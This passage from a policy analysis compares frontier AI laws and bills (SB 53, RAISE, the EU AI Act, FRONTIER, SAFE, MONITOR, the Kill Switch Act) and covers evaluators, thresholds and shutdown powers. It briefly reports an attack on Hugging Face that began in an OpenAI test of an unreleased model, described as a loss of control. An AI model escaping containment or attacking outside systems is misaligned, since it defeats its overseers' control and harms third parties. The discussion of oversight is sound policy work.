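Banks also receive far more scrutiny. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to find real problems in the areas they have time to examine and to miss others. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic in the same article, saying that companies rarely volunteer such access. Their views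 are compatible, because a small team can improve oversight a good deal and still be too small to certify that a company is safe.

Relying on a few trusted groups is also risky. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public learns about both. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Anthropic has tried to limit conflicts by preventing METR researchers outside the embedded team from seeing that team's work. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder for METR to notice the same problem at two companies.

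A common fund would solve part of the problem. If each of the six companies that signed the Accord paid $50 million a year into it, the fund would have $300 million a year, 30 times CAISI's budget. An independent board could then choose the evaluators, so that they would not lose their next contract for writing a critical report. The companies could set up such a fund without a new law, but any of them could stop paying after a report it disliked. Evaluators would also still need each company's permission to enter, which matters most when a company has something to hide.

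## Laws and bills that regulate advanced AI directly

A law could require AI companies to admit outside evaluators and could let officials stop a dangerous model. Legislators have mostly started with weaker powers. California and New York require developers to disclose how they handle risk, and the European Union also requires them to reduce it. Several bills that members of Congress published in the second half of 2026 would let federal officials halt a model's release or use.

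### The 2023 proposal and the California veto

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) was written by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to govern: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and models can spread quickly. It proposes a three-part system for regulating them.

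1. Standards: experts and officials would write safety standards for developers and update them often.
2. Visibility: developers would register and report to a regulator, and the law would protect whistleblowers.
3. Compliance: a regulator could penalise developers that broke the standards, or developers would need a licence to release a model and perhaps to build one.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed initial standards that would require developers to test for dangerous abilities, bring in outside experts, use the results to decide whether and how to release a model, and reassess it afterwards. They thought stricter rules might follow, such as requiring developers to avoid large jumps in ability from one model to the next. They considered self-regulation a useful first step but unlikely to be enough. They did not choose between penalties and licences, and they acknowledged that their definition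 of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

A government that only monitors AI has the second part of this system without the other two.

California's SB 1047 would have put much of the proposal into law in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an auditor each year and keep the ability to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The state could have sued developers for breaking these rules, but they would not have needed a licence.

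Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Besides asking for more evidence, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. Yet he agreed with the bill's sponsor that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

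Newsom's point about small models is correct, but it supports a broader law as much as it supports having no law. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The main difference from the bill he vetoed is that SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model.

### Laws already passed

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers above the threshold have to publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also have to publish a safety framework and follow it, though the company, not the state, largely decides what the framework contains. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

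New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires approval before release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names Illinois's SB 315 alongside the two states' laws as a closely related law, in a passage on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. That consensus covers only disclosure and a company's duty to follow its own framework.

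The EU's AI Act requires more of developers. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can contest this and the European Commission can add models below that level. That threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so these extra duties apply to smaller models than California's law does.

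The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. After four months, it is too early to judge whether the Commission would take a leading American model off the European market.

The AI Act regulates AI directly, but it does not require developers to get a license or other permission before releasing a model. A developer that reports a serious risk and does nothing about it breaks the law.

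### The FRONTIER Act

In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. In July they introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. According to Trahan's summary, it would put developers into three tiers, with each tier carrying all the duties of the one below it.

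1. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
2. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
3. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

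The penalties are much larger than California's. A breach could cost up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, which would be about 22 per cent of average yearly revenue for a company that only just qualified as very large.

The standard for adequate precautions is weaker. Verification organisations would check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but had a 5 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $50 billion, so the model could pass. Few people would let a company take that risk on their behalf, especially if the company kept much of the gain.

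If a verification organisation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons, committing certain crimes without human oversight, or escaping control.

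### Stronger bills and a ban

Two proposals from late 2026 would give officials more power. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Jacobs said "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

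Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare SAFE and MONITOR with Trahan's November revision of FRONTIER and consider SAFE the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. MONITOR would create a licensing system, while FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

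SAFE is also the first of these bills to deal directly with AI that speeds up its own development. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grew, or on the resources it put into building them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Three years earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had suggested avoiding large jumps in capability as a possible future standard.

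The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, is narrower. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| Bill | Who is covered | What triggers action | Who could stop a model | Who tests or reports | State laws |
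|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | An imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Licensed private organisations, for very large developers | The July text blocks new state duties in the areas it covers; the November revision keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | A planned release, which needs approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations | Keeps stronger state laws |
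| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers of frontier models | A model that fails federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce secretary | Government evaluators inside companies | Keeps stronger state laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before | A covered incident | Department of Homeland Security | Companies report incidents within 15 days | Lieu opposes making federal standards a ceiling |

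The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would make the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409 mandatory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline.

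Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies instead of models. Under a framework she published in October, companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter approved by Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that she has not introduced the framework as a bill and that it doesn't define "AI company".

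Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. The other bills would let officials stop a model after finding a problem with it, whereas this bill's pause and ban would apply even if officials had found no problem. But a ban depends on officials recognising superintelligence before a company has built it, and current tests can't reliably tell them that.

### Whether the bills would cover another Hugging Face attack

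The attack on Hugging Face prompted several of these proposals, so it is useful to check whether they would have covered it. The Kill Switch Act probably would not have. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack, but according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model the company had not released.

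MONITOR's licence would also have come too late, because it applies at release. FRONTIER would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control, and its emergency power covers internal use. But to use that power, the commerce secretary would have had to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That would have been hard to show after a break-in at one technology company.

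SAFE looks best suited to dealing with such an attack, because its evaluators would work inside the company before release. But the test itself was the dangerous activity, so a law would have to set containment standards for testing as well as for the models being tested. It is not yet clear how SAFE would do that.

### What happens to state laws

Much of the argument in Congress has been about whether a federal law should replace state ones (preemption). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have blocked state rules on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of the loss of state laws.

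The July version of FRONTIER was narrower. It barred states only from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting, and left states free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's November revision would preserve any state law that protects people better than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that she had published a summary but no bill text.

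A single national rule would be simpler for companies and would prevent states from making conflicting demands. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act are similar enough that a developer can do much of the compliance work for both at once, so the case for federal preemption is weaker than if the state laws differed more. Replacing them could still be worthwhile if the federal law were stronger.

### Compliance costs and the advantage of large firms

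There are few good figures on what these laws cost developers, so the evidence is indirect. SB 53 has applied throughout 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and Astra between February and September, so the law's disclosure rules evidently didn't stop a leading developer from releasing models quickly. Outside evaluation costs more, but Anthropic has voluntarily accepted some of that cost. It expects to invest $1 billion with Accenture over five years, or $200 million a year, which is about 6 per cent of the annual AI spending at which a company counts as very large under FRONTIER.

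Waiting for approval could burden developers more than the paperwork. With a 30-day review, each model would reach customers a month late, although work on the next one could continue. If time horizons double every four months, the newest model on sale would have a time horizon about 16 per cent shorter than it would without the review. With a 60-day review, it would be 29 per cent shorter. Customers would notice the difference, but it would not cripple the American AI industry, whereas a long queue at the licensing office would do much more damage.

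Compliance costs can also protect the largest companies from competition. Suppose a safety programme costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.6 per cent of annual AI spending for a developer that spends $3.3 billion, but 20 per cent for one that spends $100 million. A uniform licence would therefore favour OpenAI and its largest rivals.

FRONTIER's tiers largely resolve this objection. The smaller developer in the example would spend well under $1 billion on AI over three years, so it would not have to write a framework or hire an auditor. It would only have to publish a report on each frontier model and disclose incidents. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, as saying that the bill focuses on a "handful" of companies. The drawback is that a small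 company can still build a dangerous model.

The objection applies more strongly to Jayapal's charter, because even small companies would need one. She tries to limit the power of large firms in another way, by forbidding a company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

### Whether government has enough expertise

CAISI's $10 million a year would not cover the work that SAFE would give it. The June draft included $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That is still small next to the $10 billion or more that each very large developer spends on AI over three years.

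FRONTIER's sponsors would rely on private verifiers instead. In a collection of endorsements from Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" would not work, because AI changes faster than the law. He wants competing verifiers that answer to the government for results. His organisation promotes this model, so he is not neutral.

But few such verifiers exist yet. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, therefore argues that government should do the testing at first and gradually hand it over if a healthy market develops. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that, with only about five frontier developers, having government do the testing could be faster than building a new industry for it, and more independent.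 Gottheimer also thinks outside testers lack the security clearances to replace government reviews.

Their arguments are persuasive for the most dangerous capabilities, because a small team of officials can concentrate on a few companies and use classified information. They are weaker for routine checks on whether a company has followed its own framework, which private auditors could do. In either case, a legislature has to pay for enough experts before the duties take effect, or the reviews will be superficial or slow.

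### Thresholds that go out of date

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies to every law that relies on training computation, but some are easier to update. The European Commission can change its 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would leave changes to Congress.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires officials to set the threshold so that it covers dangerous models, taking better training methods into account, but it only allows them to raise the number. Suppose a dangerous model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today. Even at the slow rate of improvement that Barnett cites, developers could train an equally capable model a year later with about 7 × 10²⁵. The new model would not count as a frontier model, and officials could not lower the threshold to cover it. Congress could fix this by changing "increase" to "adjust"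 in the bill.

The Kill Switch Act sets its thresholds in dollars instead. A new model can't have earned $500 million in the previous year, so the Act might not cover the most capable systems until they have been on sale for some time. Falling computing prices would also move some systems below the $100 million threshold.

An outdated threshold of either kind would do less harm if it decided only which models officials tested.

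### How an administration could abuse the power

A president with the power to stop a model can use that power to punish a company he dislikes. Events in 2026 made this danger hard to dismiss. The Center for American Progress points out that OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for classified military systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic over the terms of a similar contract. The export controls on Anthropic followed in June.

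Members of both parties objected to how officials used those controls. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) describes a letter in which Liccardo, Obernolte, Lieu and Franklin asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria. In August, five Democratic senators complained about the administration's unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026).

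Opponents of licensing could cite this record as a reason to give the government no such power. The senators instead argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) that predictable reviews require a law, with public standards so that companies know the rules. The government already has the power to stop a model, so a law limiting how officials use that power could reduce the scope for abuse.

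FRONTIER's July text contains such limits.

- The commerce secretary must normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
- A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding that explains the danger, and expires after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new one.
- The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
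- Congress receives every order.
- No other federal official may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The last limit might have prevented the June export controls, depending on how the administration justified them. A company could still lose up to 135 days of sales, a long time in this industry, before the secretary had to renew the finding. The president can also dismiss the secretary at will, and the secretary would appoint the official who licenses the verification organisations.

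Senate negotiators have also discussed involving the courts. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were considering a "duty of care" that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Federal courts might have a role in blocking a model, and companies could challenge the decision in those courts. A president has less influence over judges than over a cabinet secretary, but judges would take longer to act and would depend on experts to explain the danger.

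Licensing leaves more room for abuse than an emergency order, because officials can hurt a company by doing nothing. The American AI Security Act avoids this by letting a developer release its model if the government misses its deadline. But an overworked NSA would then let models through unchecked, so automatic release makes sense only if the reviewers have enough staff.

### When AI companies ask for regulation

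CSIS notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models around the time of the first global AI summit, in 2023. OpenAI's 2026 call for mandatory testing has made critics suspect that the company wants rules its smaller rivals will struggle to meet.

One way to test that suspicion is to see how much the proposal would burden OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that the mandatory test would have force only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. It also argues that liability for severe harm would give the other duties consequences, but OpenAI's plan states this only as a general principle. The demanding parts of the plan are thus the least developed. But a rule can serve OpenAI's interests and still be good, and people with no stake in the company also support mandatory testing.

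In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let a federal judge suspend a model if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would override certain state laws, although the company had written in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. The draft would also have protected Anthropic from another export ban, because it barred every other department and official from suspending a model.

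Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a tougher plan that Amodei outlined on 30 November. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and government could block models that failed independent tests. He also suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful model to develop its successor. If a company would otherwise produce a new generation every four months, the wait would leave it with about two a year instead of three. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

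In a letter that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition asked senators to make sure that the government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards. This is a useful test for company proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic can advise on what is feasible, but a law that mainly enforced rules they wrote for themselves would add little to what they already promise.

### Whether Congress can pass a law

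The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. Sponsors of the other bills will probably have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules. But Cruz hopes the parties will find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. A narrow bill with his support would have a better chance than a ban or a full licensing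 system.

Even a successful bill might take effect slowly. Under SAFE, the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most duties would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, government evaluators might not begin routine testing until September 2028. Legislators could shorten the wait by giving CAISI more money at once and starting with duties that need little preparation, such as incident reports and access for existing testers.
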